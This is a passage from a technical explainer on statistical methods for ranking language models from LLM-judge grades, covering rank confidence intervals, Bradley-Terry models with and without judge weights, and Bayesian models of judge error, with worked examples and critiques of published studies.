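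Xie, Singh and Zhang (2009), in *Confidence Intervals for Population Ranks in the Presence of Ties*, change the definition of rank. As Mogstad and colleagues describe it, the method replaces the sudden jump in rank with a smooth transition, so a candidate that is almost level with another counts as partly ahead of it. The user has to choose how gradual the transition is. Xie and colleagues applied their method to 79 health facilities for American veterans, and Vossler and colleagues used it for the bootstrap intervals in the simplex study.

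Mogstad and colleagues avoid resampling ranks and work with the gaps between candidates instead. To find an interval for A's rank, they put an interval around each of A's gaps to the other candidates, wide enough that all of these intervals are right together with 95% probability. If a gap's interval lies entirely on one side of zero, the other candidate is clearly ahead of A or clearly behind it. A's rank interval then runs from

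1 + (number of candidates clearly ahead) to K − (number of candidates clearly behind).

The bootstrap can still give the widths of the intervals around the gaps. Unlike ranks, gaps do not jump, so the method remains valid for ties and near ties, and it needs no tuning. Chetverikov and colleagues provide it as an R package.

In the worked example with 100 questions, the interval around each of A's gaps extends about 2.35 standard errors in each direction. D is 18 points, or 3.2 standard errors, behind A, so it clearly ranks below A. B and C are too close to A to separate from it. A's rank interval therefore runs from 1 to 3, the same as with the simple bootstrap.

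These methods need a reasonably large sample. In *Finite- and large-sample inference for ranks using multinomial data*, Bazylik, Mogstad and colleagues (2025) developed a version that is valid for samples of any size. They designed it for polls in which each person chooses one party, but it would also suit a judge that only picks the best answer to each question. To compare models A and B, the method uses only the questions on which the judge picked A or B. If the two are equally good, each of those picks is like a fair coin toss, so exact probabilities are easy to calculate.

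None of these methods corrects the judges. With 10,000 questions, they would all still put C first in the worked example.

### One rank or the whole ranking

A 95% confidence level can apply to each candidate's interval separately or to all the intervals together. Mogstad and colleagues call the first kind marginal and the second simultaneous. Each marginal interval has a 95% chance of containing its candidate's true rank, so about one in 20 will miss. For 19 candidates, the chance that every marginal interval is right would be only 38% if the misses were independent. Simultaneous intervals are wider, so that there is a 95% chance that all of them contain the true ranks.

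A buyer who wants to know where one model ranks needs a marginal interval, while someone who publishes a leaderboard and wants to make claims about every model on it needs simultaneous intervals. Tests on real models measure coverage in a way that suits marginal intervals, because a 95% method may miss one candidate in 20.

In the worked example, simultaneous intervals raise the margin around each gap from about 2.35 to 2.57 standard errors. With 100 questions, B leads D by 2.64 standard errors, so the marginal and simultaneous intervals give the same result. With 90 questions, B's lead is 2.51 standard errors, which is between the two margins. The marginal intervals stay at 1 to 3 for B and 4 only for D, but the simultaneous ones widen to 1 to 4 for B and 3 to 4 for D.

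A buyer may only want to know which models could be among the best few. Mogstad and colleagues construct a set that contains all of the true best few with 95% probability. They applied this method to 397 neighbourhoods in the Seattle area, ranked by how well children from poor families do later in life. They could not exclude even the lowest-ranked one from the top four. The estimates differed too little, relative to their sampling errors, to support a detailed ranking.

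### Do narrow intervals indicate a reliable judge?

Some researchers use interval width to assess the judges themselves. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested how consistent 13 language models were as judges. Their first measure is how often a judge's verdict on two answers changes when the answers swap places. Their second is how many of a judge's verdicts on all the pairs among six answers would have to change to fit a single ranking.

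Both measures of inconsistency rose with the width of the confidence intervals on Arena-Hard-Auto, an automated leaderboard that rates models from pairwise comparisons (Spearman correlations of 0.64 and 0.60). Feng and colleagues treat a narrower interval as a sign of more reliable judging, and conclude that their measures can help select judges for such leaderboards.

This is partly reasonable, because a judge whose verdicts are partly random will produce wider intervals than a consistent one. Feng and colleagues also have better evidence that consistency matters. On questions from another benchmark, RewardBench2, with known preferences, the less consistent judges made more errors, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.88. But that evidence relies on labels from outside the grades, and it concerns consistency, not interval width.

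The worked example shows how width can mislead. Suppose each judge grades 1,000 questions alone, and we bootstrap its grades separately.

| Candidate | True rank | Interval from judge 1 | Interval from judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 to 3 | 2 to 3 |
| C | 3 | 2 to 3 | 1 only |
| D | 4 | 4 only | 4 only |

Judge 2's intervals are narrower, averaging 1.5 ranks against 2 for judge 1, but they contain only two of the four true ranks, while judge 1's contain all four. The two judges' pass rates have almost the same sampling error. Judge 2's ranking looks more certain because its leniency puts C 10 points ahead of A, while judge 1 correctly puts A, B and C only 3 points apart.

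## Bradley-Terry models: ranking from pairwise wins, with and without judge weights

A Bradley-Terry model ranks candidates by how often they beat one another. Ernst Zermelo worked out the method for chess tournaments in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Chatbot Arena uses it to turn users' votes into a leaderboard, and researchers apply it the same way to LLM judges' verdicts.

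### The model

In this section, i and j both stand for candidates, and h stands for a judge. Every candidate i has an unknown strength sᵢ. The probability that it beats candidate j depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))).

Two candidates of equal strength each win half the time. A lead of 1 in strength gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same amount to every strength leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the convention is to make the strengths add up to zero.

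Let yᵢⱼ be the number of times that i beat j. The log-likelihood of all the results is

Σ [yᵢⱼ log P(i beats j) + yⱼᵢ log P(j beats i)],

with the sum running over all pairs of candidates. The fitted strengths are those that make this sum as large as possible. A computer finds them in small steps, and there is only one solution unless the candidates split into two groups that never meet, or of which one wins every comparison with the other. In the case of a group that always wins, its strengths would grow without limit.

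### From grades to wins

A judge can compare two answers directly or grade them separately, in which case the answer with the higher grade counts as the winner. One judge's grades for 19 answers to the same question yield 171 comparisons.

This conversion keeps the order of the grades but discards the distances between them. Suppose candidate X always gets 4 out of 5, while Y gets a 5 on 60% of questions and a 1 on the rest. X has the higher mean, 4.0 against 3.4, but Y wins 60% of the comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry model ranks Y first. *Better than Average* (2021), a paper on evaluating language systems, recommends the model partly because it is more robust than the mean, since a few extreme scores cannot decide the ranking. This robustness helps if the extreme scores are judge errors, but not if Y really does fail badly on 40% of questions.

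Equal grades are common. In the worked example, judge 1 gives A and B the same grade on about 58% of questions, if their successes are independent. A scale with more levels removes fewer ties than one might expect, because LLM judges use few of the levels. Gera and colleagues found that judges grading from 0 to 100 kept returning to particular values, which caused many ties.

The simplest treatment gives each side half a point. Rao and Kupper proposed a separate model for ties in 1967, with an extra parameter θ that is at least 1:

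P(i beats j) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + θ exp(sⱼ)).

The probability of a tie is the probability that neither candidate wins. If θ = 1, ties never happen and the formula is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. With a larger θ, a candidate needs a clearer advantage to win.

### Why it often ranks as averaging does

At the maximum of the log-likelihood, its slope with respect to each strength is zero. For candidate i, this gives

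points won by i = Σⱼ Nᵢⱼ × P(i beats j),

where Nᵢⱼ is the number of comparisons between i and j, and a tie is worth half a point. The fitted model therefore predicts exactly as many points for every candidate as it actually won.

Now suppose that every pair meets equally often. If i has a higher fitted strength than another candidate l, it has a better chance than l does against each of the remaining candidates, and a better than even chance against l itself. Its predicted total is therefore higher than l's, and so is its actual total. Counting total points therefore gives the same ranking as the fitted strengths.

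With right-or-wrong grades, there is a further step to the mean. If xᵢ and xⱼ are the two grades, each 0 or 1, then i wins

1/2 + (xᵢ − xⱼ)/2

points from the comparison. This is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 1/2 for a tie. Adding these up over all questions, judges and opponents gives

share of points = 1/2 + K/(2(K − 1)) × (mean score of i − mean score of all candidates).

With complete data, two score levels and half-point ties, a model's share of points is a linear function of its mean score, so a Bradley-Terry model must rank the models in the same order as the plain mean.

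| Candidate | True rank | Mean score | Share of points | Fitted strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 3 | 0.69 | 54.5% | 0.14 |
| A | 1 | 0.67 | 53.2% | 0.10 |
| B | 2 | 0.64 | 51.2% | 0.04 |
| D | 4 | 0.49 | 41.2% | −0.27 |

In the worked example, the order is still C, A, B, D, because judge 2's leniency towards C produces extra wins for C.

With more than two score levels, Bradley-Terry ranks by share of points, which can give a different order from the mean, as it did for X and Y. A simple count of wins and half-wins still gives the same order as Bradley-Terry.

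### What breaks the equivalence

On Chatbot Arena, many pairs of models never meet, and some models face stronger opponents than others. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of that site, explains that an average win rate would ignore the strength of the opponents. A Bradley-Terry model accounts for this, because a win over a strong opponent raises the winner's fitted strength more than a win over a weak one.

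LLM judges often work from incomplete comparisons too, because comparing every pair takes many judgments. A common shortcut is to compare each candidate only with one fixed model, called an anchor. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) compared the rankings from nine anchors with the ranking from all pairs. Kendall's tau was between 0.913 and 0.957, so the anchor rankings reversed only about 2% to 4% of pairs. Agreement with Chatbot Arena's human ranking was far lower, between 0.43 and 0.51.

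Comparing too few pairs of models can make the fit unstable. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, kept the number of comparisons fixed but concentrated them on fewer of the 990 pairs among 45 models. With 44 pairs, the minimum that connects all the models, the resulting ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.61 with the ranking from all pairs. The correlation rose to 0.82 with twice as many pairs and to 0.91 with about a quarter of all pairs.

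Excluding self-grading also leaves comparisons out, but here Bradley-Terry ranks the models better than the mean does. In the earlier example, judges 1 and 2 are candidates alongside E and F, and the mean wrongly put judge 2 first. A Bradley-Terry model compares grades only if they come from the same judge, so a judge's general leniency cancels out. Judge 1 wins 53% of the points against E and 59% against F, while judge 2 wins 51.5% and 57.5%. The fitted strengths, measured from E, are about 0.12 for judge 1, 0.06 for judge 2 and −0.24 for F, which is the true order. Vossler and colleagues also had no judge grade its own family, so on their data Bradley-Terry and plain averaging need not give the same order.

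The treatment of ties can also change the ranking. Suppose each pair among three candidates meets 100 times. Candidate I beats L 40 times and ties with it 60 times, while candidate M beats L 70 times and loses 30 times. I and M split their comparisons evenly, without ties. If a tie counts as half a point, both have 70 points against L and finish level. In the Rao-Kupper model, the probability of a tie is proportional to P(i beats j) × P(j beats i), so a tie affects the strengths like one win plus one loss. I's record against L then amounts to 100 wins and 60 losses, which is worse than M's 70 and 30, so M finishes first. Roger Davidson's 1970 tie model depends only on total points when all pairs meet equally often, so it leaves I and M level.

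Discarding ties is simpler still, but it leaves different pairs with different numbers of comparisons. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) found that Bradley-Terry rankings did poorly when a large share of comparisons were ties. In a simulation with five models, though, the correlation with a ranking by averages stayed at 0.8 until half of the outcomes were ties. When Xu and colleagues removed all ties as a check, the rankings on three public datasets did not change, and on their own data only two pairs of models swapped places.

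### Intervals for strengths and ranks

There are two usual ways to attach uncertainty to the strengths. The bootstrap draws whole questions, as in the previous section, and refits the model each time. A Wald interval uses the shape of the likelihood instead. If the log-likelihood falls steeply on both sides of its maximum, the data allow only a narrow range of strengths. The curvature at the maximum gives a standard error, and the 95% interval is

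fitted strength ± 1.96 × standard error.

The same formula works for the gap between two strengths, if the standard error accounts for their covariance. Mogstad and colleagues' method then converts these gaps into rank intervals.

The Wald formula is quick, but it treats every comparison as independent evidence, which is wrong if the comparisons come from grades. In the worked example with 100 questions, the formula happens to be about right, giving a standard error of 0.10 for the gap between C and A. If we add 15 more candidates of similar quality, the grades of C and A stay the same, and so does the real uncertainty about the gap between them. But the Wald standard error falls below 0.05, because each judge's grades now yield 171 comparisons per question instead of 6. The intervals would be less than half as wide as they should be. Resampling whole questions avoids this problem.

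Like the bootstrap, even a correct Wald interval covers only sampling uncertainty.

### How much the choice matters in practice

*JuStRank*, Gera and colleagues' benchmark of 48 judges, directly tested the choice between means and Bradley-Terry. It used an analysis of variance to measure how this and other choices affected the LLM judges' agreement with Chatbot Arena. The choice of judge model mattered most, with an effect size of 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, followed by the form of the question to the judge, at 0.51. The aggregation rule had an effect size of 0.02, which was not statistically significant.

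Kendall's tau varied with the form of the question. It averaged 0.75 when judges scored answers from 0 to 100, 0.71 when they compared each answer with an anchor, and 0.68 when the score came from the probability of answering "yes" to whether the response was good. The reference ranking was a Bradley-Terry fit to about 300,000 human votes. If that favoured any aggregator, it would have been Bradley-Terry, so its lack of an advantage is fairly convincing. But each ranking came from a single judge, so the test did not cover panels.

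*RankJudge* (2026) found similar stability when ranking judges instead of candidates. It scored 21 judges on pairs of conversations in which one was known to be worse, and the ranking remained stable when another rating system replaced Bradley-Terry.

Asking judges to compare answers instead of marking them one at a time can bring larger gains. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt turned five benchmarks with answer keys into free-form questions and ranked 10 to 27 models with five LLM judges. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model to direct comparisons and also had the judges mark single answers as correct or incorrect. The two methods did about equally well with a strong judge, but with a weak judge on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the distance from the true ranking was 38.2% with single-answer marking and 20% with comparisons.

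The aggregator alone cannot explain that gain, because the judges saw different material. A weak judge may not know the right answer but still recognise the better of two. The appearance of the answers may also help the judge. In about 60% of pairs, both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge had to rely on superficial features. A ranking from those pairs alone still reached a tau of 0.68, against about 0.8 for all pairs. Better models apparently write answers that look better. Appearance would be a less useful guide to a model trained to write impressive answers.

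### Giving each judge its own weight

The methods so far count every judge equally, but in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* the majority vote did worse than the two best judges. Without human votes to identify the better judges, any weights have to come from the judges' verdicts.

Xu and colleagues add one number per judge, its discrimination γₕ:

P(judge h prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γₕ(sᵢ − sⱼ))).

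A judge with a large γₕ nearly always prefers the stronger candidate, even if the gap is small. A judge with γₕ near zero chooses almost at random. The ordinary model is the special case in which every γₕ equals 1. Doubling all the strengths and halving all the γₕ would give the same probabilities, so Xu and colleagues fix the scale by requiring the logarithms of the γₕ to sum to zero. They also require every γₕ to be positive, because otherwise reversing the whole ranking and the sign of every γₕ would fit the data equally well.

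Crowd-BT, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2013 for human crowd workers, models unreliable judges differently. A judge follows the ordinary Bradley-Terry probabilities with probability η and reverses its verdict otherwise. If η is at least one half, this is equivalent to mixing a skilled judge with a coin toss. Such a judge makes mistakes even when one answer is far better, whereas a judge with low discrimination makes them mainly when the answers are close in quality. Xu and colleagues think low discrimination describes LLM judges better, because LLM judges rarely behave like adversaries or random clickers.

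The earlier derivation extends to these weights. Suppose every judge compares every pair equally often, N times. Setting the slope for sᵢ to zero gives

Σₕ γₕ × (points for i from judge h) = N Σₕ γₕ Σⱼ P(judge h prefers i to j).

The right-hand side is larger for a stronger candidate, because each probability in it rises with sᵢ. The fitted strengths therefore rank candidates in the same order as the left-hand side, which is a weighted total of the points from each judge. On complete data, this means the judge-aware model ranks by a weighted average of the judges' win rates. Unlike plain averaging, it also provides a way to choose the weights.

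The weights come from agreement with the common ranking. Setting the slope for γₕ to zero gives

Σ (sᵢ − sⱼ) × (points for i over j from judge h − predicted points) = 0,

where the sum runs over all pairs. A judge gets a high γₕ if its wins are lopsided and mostly go to the candidates that the fitted ranking puts on top. That ranking itself depends on the weights, so the computer has to find both together.

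The weighted model works well if the judges differ in sharpness but treat all candidates alike. With right-or-wrong grades, constancy and small gaps, γₕ is roughly proportional to Youden's index, r − w. If judge 1 has r − w = 0.6 and a weak second judge passes 55% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones (r − w = 0.1), the model gives judge 1 about six times as much weight. A plain average of the two would need about 70% more questions to separate A from B with the same certainty. Under constancy, both rules give the true order with enough questions, so the weights only reduce the number needed.

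### Tests of the judge-aware model

Xu and colleagues first tested their model on simulated comparisons with 10 to 100 candidates and 5 to 20 judges, generating 500 datasets for each setting. The judge-aware model's 95% intervals contained the true values close to 95% of the time. The unweighted model's intervals contained them too rarely, and even less often as the number of comparisons grew, because the intervals shrank around biased estimates.

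The judge-aware model had an advantage in this test because Xu and colleagues generated the data from it. The test also measured the coverage of strengths, not ranks, and the unweighted model would eventually find the right order in these simulations. The simulated judges compared all pairs about equally often, and each judge was more likely to prefer the stronger candidate, so total points follow the true order in the long run. The unweighted strengths follow the same order as total points, but their values are wrong because the model uses one common scale for sharp and dull judges. The simulation shows that unweighted intervals for strengths can be badly overconfident, but not that the ranking itself becomes "confidently wrong".

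In a test on real data, ten judges compared answers by 20 models from an early version of Chatbot Arena. Xu and colleagues checked the resulting rankings against a Bradley-Terry ranking from human votes. Spearman's correlation was 0.9955 for the weighted model and 0.9699 for the unweighted one. With 20 models, these values correspond to sums of squared rank differences of 6 and 40. Three swaps between neighbours could produce a sum of 6.

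The most visible change was GPT-4's rise from third place to first, ahead of two Claude models. This matches the human ranking on first place, but the weighted model's estimates show GPT-4 almost tied with the next model, Claude-v1. GPT-4's weighted strength was 0.728, with an interval from 0.515 to 0.941, and Claude-v1's was 0.725.

Weighting the judges made less difference on Xu and colleagues' largest dataset, which has 45 models, 18 judges and 36,000 comparisons. No model moved more than four places. The correlation between the weighted and unweighted rankings, calculated from the published ranks, is about 0.995.

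They also report that weighting makes the intervals narrower. The average width fell from 0.211 to 0.185 on the 45-model dataset and from 0.278 to 0.264 on Chatbot Arena. But weighting also brings the strengths closer together. On Chatbot Arena, the weighted strengths span 1.31 units from the best model to the worst, compared with 1.93 for the unweighted strengths. Relative to that span, the weighted intervals are wider on both datasets. Part of their width comes from uncertainty about the common scale, which does not affect the order. Comparing the raw widths therefore gives little evidence about which ranking is more precise.

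Xu and colleagues also tested a panel that deliberately mixed two judges they considered good with six they considered worse. Weighting the judges raised Spearman's correlation with the reference ranking from 0.832 to 0.921. The model's input did not include which judges were considered good, but it gave those two the highest discriminations, 3.5 and 2.9. Of the six supposedly worse judges, Qwen3-235B came close at 2.8, and the weakest scored 0.05.

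This test used the weighted model's own ranking from the full dataset as the reference. The result shows that weights help a poor panel reproduce what the same method would find with more data and more judges, but not that the full-dataset ranking is correct. A method with a stable bias could also do well on this test.

A judge's discrimination is hard to guess from its size. On MT-Bench, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B had a discrimination of 1.80, while the 671-billion-parameter deepseek-chat had 1.13. Most judges had similar values on a second dataset, UltraFeedback, but Llama-4-Scout, for example, rose from 0.09 to 0.80. A weight that suits one benchmark may therefore be wrong for another.

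### BT-σ and the correction for answer order

*Who can we trust?* presents nearly the same model, called BT-σ. It divides the difference in strength by a number σₕ for each judge, so 1/σₕ corresponds to γₕ. When a judge chooses between answers A and B, it assigns a probability to each letter, and BT-σ uses these probabilities instead of the final choice. This "soft" version of Bradley-Terry treats a probability of 0.7 as seven tenths of a win, while the "hard" version rounds it up to a full win.

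The main test used SummEval, a collection of 100 news articles with 16 machine-written summaries each. Eight small open models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, compared all pairs of summaries on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The table gives the Spearman correlation with human scores, multiplied by 100 and averaged over articles and the four criteria.

| Method | Correlation × 100 |
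|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 45.15 |
| Hard Bradley-Terry | 47.34 |
| Crowd-BT | 48.35 |
| Soft Bradley-Terry | 49.40 |
| BT-σ | 50.50 |

Every judge compared every pair, so the strengths fitted by soft Bradley-Terry must follow the order of each summary's total probability of winning. Averaging would therefore have produced the same ranking if it had used the same probabilities. *Who can we trust?* attributes the gain over averaging to the global ranking that Bradley-Terry imposes, but this cannot explain the gap between averaging and soft Bradley-Terry.

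They probably did not use the same probabilities. LLM judges often favour the answer in a particular position, so the probability that i beats j depends on which comes first. Before fitting any Bradley-Terry model, the researchers corrected for this by averaging the two orders:

corrected pᵢⱼ = (pᵢⱼ + 1 − pⱼᵢ) / 2,

where pᵢⱼ is the probability of preferring i when i comes first. They describe this step only for the Bradley-Terry methods, and define the plain average in terms of the uncorrected pᵢⱼ. As defined, the average judges each summary only by the comparisons in which it came first.

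A constant preference for the first position would not matter, because it would raise every summary's average equally. But suppose two summaries both win 80% of the time when they come first, while one wins 50% and the other 30% when they come second. Their uncorrected averages are equal, but their corrected averages are 65% and 55%.

Other figures in the paper suggest that order effects were strong. The paper reports how often a judge's preferences form a cycle, in which i beats j, j beats k and k beats i. On Topical-Chat, a second dataset with six replies per conversation, the average rate for one criterion was 0.44. If each pair had a single winner, at most 8 of the 20 triples among six replies could be cyclic, a rate of 0.40. An average of 0.44 is possible only if the winner of some pairs depended on the order of the replies.

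The 4.25-point gap therefore probably comes from the correction for answer order, though no experiment in the paper applies that correction to the plain average. The comparison between soft Bradley-Terry and BT-σ is fairer, because both use corrected probabilities. In that comparison, the gain from judge weights is 1.1 points on SummEval, 1.4 on Topical-Chat and 1.6 on a small set of search queries. But with three judges instead of eight on Topical-Chat, BT-σ did no better than soft Bradley-Terry. The paper's significance tests compare its methods with the uncorrected average, so they do not establish that the weights help.

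### Cycles

No set of strengths can represent a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, all three have the same number of points and a Bradley-Terry model rates them equal. It then predicts a 50-50 split for every pair, although the actual split is 70-30.

Cycles can come from random errors, or from a judge that weighs different qualities in different pairs. They can also arise when the judge's ranking on each question is consistent. Suppose a judge ranks three models' answers A, B, C on one question, B, C, A on the next and C, A, B on a third. Over the three questions, A beats B twice, B beats C twice and C beats A twice.

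In *Who can we trust?*, hard Bradley-Terry often did better than soft Bradley-Terry for single judges with many contradictions, because it uses only the direction of each preference and ignores the erratic sizes of the probabilities. Soft Bradley-Terry did better across the whole panel, where some of the contradictions cancelled out. BT-σ gives less weight to judges whose preferences often form cycles, since no ranking can predict their verdicts well. On SummEval, the correlation between 1/σₕ and freedom from cycles was 0.90.

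### Consistency is not correctness

The correlation between 1/σₕ and a judge's agreement with human scores was lower, at 0.72 on SummEval and 0.67 on Topical-Chat. The measure is still useful when no labels are available, because inconsistent judges also tend to be wrong. But a judge that always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent, and the model cannot distinguish it from a judge that always picks the better one.

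*Who can we trust?* acknowledges that if most judges are consistent but share a bias, the bias may persist in the ranking, and that without a ground truth nobody can distinguish such a majority from a correct minority. Xu and colleagues also warn that discrimination should be read relative to the ranking the model has learned, "not as a measure of objective correctness". Their model assumes that the judges' errors are independent once the strengths are known, and a shared bias would violate that assumption.

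Gera and colleagues' data support the same conclusion. They measured each judge's decisiveness as how far its win rates between systems exceeded those of human voters. Where humans preferred one system about 80% of the time, Llama-3.1-405B often preferred it more than 90% of the time. More decisive judges tended to rank systems better (correlation 0.55), but decisiveness was almost uncorrelated (−0.07) with how unevenly a judge treated particular systems. Giving more weight to decisive verdicts will therefore often favour better judges, but it won't protect the ranking from favouritism.

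In the worked example, the weights make the result worse. Judge 2's leniency puts C far ahead of the others, which makes judge 2's verdicts more lopsided than those of the more accurate judge 1. The judge-aware model counts more lopsided verdicts as sharper judgment, so it gives judge 2 about 1.7 times as much weight as judge 1. C's lead over A in the weighted mean grows from 2 points to 4.

In a plain average, adding a third judge like judge 1 correctly puts A ahead of C. The weighted model still gives judge 2 about 1.5 times the weight of each of the other two judges, and any ratio above 1.2 wrongly keeps C in first place.

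## Bayesian posteriors: treating the judges' accuracy as unknown

The judge-aware Bradley-Terry model gives each judge a single number for sharpness, so it cannot represent a judge that is sharp in general but favors one candidate. A Bayesian model can, because it treats the judges' error rates as unknown and carries that uncertainty into the ranking.

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what is plausible before any grades arrive. The likelihood is the probability of the actual grades under each possible combination of candidate qualities and judge error rates. The two together give the posterior, which describes what is plausible after the grades:

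posterior ∝ prior × likelihood.

### The model in the simplex study

Vossler and colleagues use the judges' grades as input, excluding any that a judge gave to a candidate from its own family. For each candidate k, the model's unknowns are the shares πₖ(1), …, πₖ(M) of answers at each true score, which add up to 1. For each judge j, the unknown is a confusion matrix. Let Cⱼₖ(t, s) be the probability that judge j gives grade s when an answer by candidate k has true score t. Under constancy, this probability is the same for every k.

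Nobody observes the true score of an answer, so the model adds up the possibilities. The probability that judge j gives grade s to an answer by candidate k is

P(s) = Σₜ πₖ(t) × Cⱼₖ(t, s).

With two levels, this is the familiar a × r + (1 − a) × w. If several judges grade the same answer, their probabilities multiply inside the sum, on the assumption that the judges err independently once the true score is fixed:

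P(s₁, …, s_J) = Σₜ πₖ(t) × C₁ₖ(t, s₁) × … × C_Jₖ(t, s_J).

Statisticians call this a mixture because it combines one group of answers for each true score. The likelihood is the product of these probabilities over all answers.

In the worked example, the formula predicts that 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 52.2% of A's answers pass both judges. If the judges' verdicts were unrelated, only 0.72 × 0.62 = 44.6% would pass both. The extra agreement is evidence that both judges respond to the same thing in the answers.

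The study's title refers to a geometric picture of this model. With three levels, any set of grade shares is a point in a triangle, which is a two-dimensional simplex. Each row of a judge's confusion matrix is such a point, so the three rows form a smaller triangle inside the large one. A candidate's grade shares are an average of the rows, weighted by its true-score shares, so they lie in the smaller triangle. This triangle fills the large one if the judge is perfect and shrinks to a point if the judge grades at random.

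We can locate the candidates' points from the grades, but not the triangle around them. Many triangles can enclose the same points, and each implies different true scores. Vossler and colleagues used this geometry to design their priors.

### From posterior draws to rank intervals

The posterior covers dozens of unknowns at once, so a computer describes it by drawing samples from it, usually with a method called Markov chain Monte Carlo. Each draw is a complete account of the grades, with true-score shares for every candidate and a confusion matrix for every judge. The draws turn into rank intervals in three steps:

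1. In each draw, calculate every candidate's mean true score, Σₜ t × πₖ(t).
2. Rank the candidates by these means.
3. For each candidate, sort its ranks from all the draws and keep the middle 95%.

The final ranking can order candidates by their average rank over the posterior draws. This resembles the bootstrap, which varies only the questions, but the draws also vary the judges' error rates.

Suppose two accounts predict the grades equally well. Their likelihoods are then equal and cancel out:

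P(account 1 given the grades) / P(account 2 given the grades) = P(account 1) / P(account 2).

This ratio does not depend on the number of questions. If the two accounts were equally plausible beforehand, they are still equally plausible after a million questions, and about half of the draws come from each. If a candidate ranks first under one account and third under the other, its interval still includes both ranks.

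Uncertainty about the judges does not always make the ranking uncertain. Under constancy, each draw applies the same error rates to A and B, so A stays ahead of B in every draw even though the interval for A's accuracy stays wide. With two score levels and judges that are better than chance, the order can remain uncertain on a very large benchmark only if constancy fails.

### A prior for uneven treatment

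The first of the study's two main priors allows departures from constancy. Its parameter, ω (omega), controls the share of a judge's behaviour towards a candidate that may be specific to that candidate. This share is zero at ω = 0, so constancy holds exactly. At ω = 8, the expected share is about 90%, so knowing a judge's error rates on one candidate helps little in estimating its error rates on another.

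At ω = 0, the model has only one confusion matrix per judge, so it cannot fit the worked example, where judge 2's pass rate is 10 points below judge 1's for A, B and D but 6 points above it for C. The posterior is centered on a compromise between these two patterns, and more questions only narrow the intervals around it. A Bayesian model that assumes each judge's confusion matrix is the same for every AI model can therefore be as overconfident as the bootstrap.

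With ω above zero, the model can attribute C's unusual grades to either judge or to both. For each candidate, two judges' right-or-wrong grades give three independent shares: the answers that both judges pass, those that only judge 1 passes and those that only judge 2 passes. These shares depend on five unknown numbers, the candidate's accuracy and two error rates for each judge, so many accounts fit equally well. The following table adds a third account to the two described earlier.

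| C's true accuracy | C's rank | Judge 1 passes, of C's right and wrong answers | Judge 2 passes, of C's right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 3 | 90% and 30% | 80% and 60% |
| 0.67 | 2 | 86% and 26% | 79% and 57% |
| 0.87 | 1 | 72% and 30% | 80% and 20% |

All three accounts predict the same grades, apart from rounding, so the posterior includes all of them. If the judges treat the other candidates evenly and each account keeps more than a few percent of the posterior probability, C's interval stays at 1 to 3 even with 10,000 questions. A's interval is then 1 to 2, B's is 2 to 3, and D's contains only rank 4. All four intervals contain the true rank, whereas only D's did with the bootstrap.

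A larger ω also allows special treatment of A, B and D. The order of A and B becomes uncertain next, because both judges put them only 3 points apart. D is so far behind that only much larger departures would change its rank.

The prior also determines how much weight each account gets. Suppose it makes small departures more plausible than large ones. The account that puts C first requires judge 1 to depart by 18 points from its usual pass rate for right answers, while the true account requires judge 2 to depart by 40 points from its usual pass rate for wrong answers. Such a prior would probably give more weight to the wrong account, so the model might still rank C first, but with an interval that includes third place.

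A few human labels would help more in estimating C's accuracy than thousands more grades from the judges. If experts mark 20 of C's answers and find 12 right, that result is about 80 times as probable if C's accuracy is 0.60 as it is if C's accuracy is 0.87. A Bayesian model can use such labels directly, because the true score of a labelled answer is known and the model doesn't have to sum over its possible values.

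### A prior for how well judges separate the scores

The second prior, with parameter β_max, concerns how well judges tell one score level from another. Vossler and colleagues built it to allow judges that are nearly useless, but not judges that tend to give better answers lower grades. With two levels, this means that r is never below w.

If a judge on a real panel preferred worse answers, the model would have to treat the judge's grades as close to noise, although reversing them would be more informative. This seems a minor drawback. Plain averaging needs a similar condition, but only for the panel as a whole, not for each judge.

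### How much the ranking depends on omega

No set of grades can show which ω is right, so Vossler and colleagues ran a sensitivity analysis, varying ω and checking how the ranking changed. They compared the resulting rankings with the model's own baseline ranking, so a high correlation shows that the ranking is stable but not that it is correct.

| Benchmark | Material | Correlation with the baseline ranking as ω rises to 8 |
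|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | Stays above 0.95 |
| MTBench | Conversations | Stays above 0.95 |
| SummEval | Summaries of news articles | Stays above 0.95 |
| Omni-MATH | Competition mathematics | Falls to 0.86 |
| MMLU Pro | Exam questions from many subjects | Falls to 0.77 |

With 20 candidates, a rank correlation of 0.95 means that models typically shift by just under two places (the root mean square of the rank differences). The typical shift rises to about three places at 0.86 and almost four at 0.77. A buyer's choice between the third- and fourth-ranked models on MMLU Pro would therefore depend heavily on an assumption about the judges.

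The rankings are unstable on MMLU Pro and Omni-MATH, whose questions have definite answers, but barely move on MTBench and SummEval, where judges assess conversation and prose. This does not quite match the expectation in the study that judges are more consistent on objective tasks, although a difficult question with a definite answer may still be hard for a judge to mark.

Vossler and colleagues conclude that rankings from LLM judges alone are robust on many datasets but not all. A robust ranking can still be wrong, however. Under a prior that treats all candidates alike, the judges are as likely to have favored a candidate as to have penalized it, so raising ω can widen every interval without moving the central estimates much. In Fiedler's biology test, where both judges wrongly preferred Qwen to Gemma 3, such a prior would give no reason to reverse them. Qwen would probably stay first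 at every ω, though its lead would become less certain as ω rose.

### The same model with other priors

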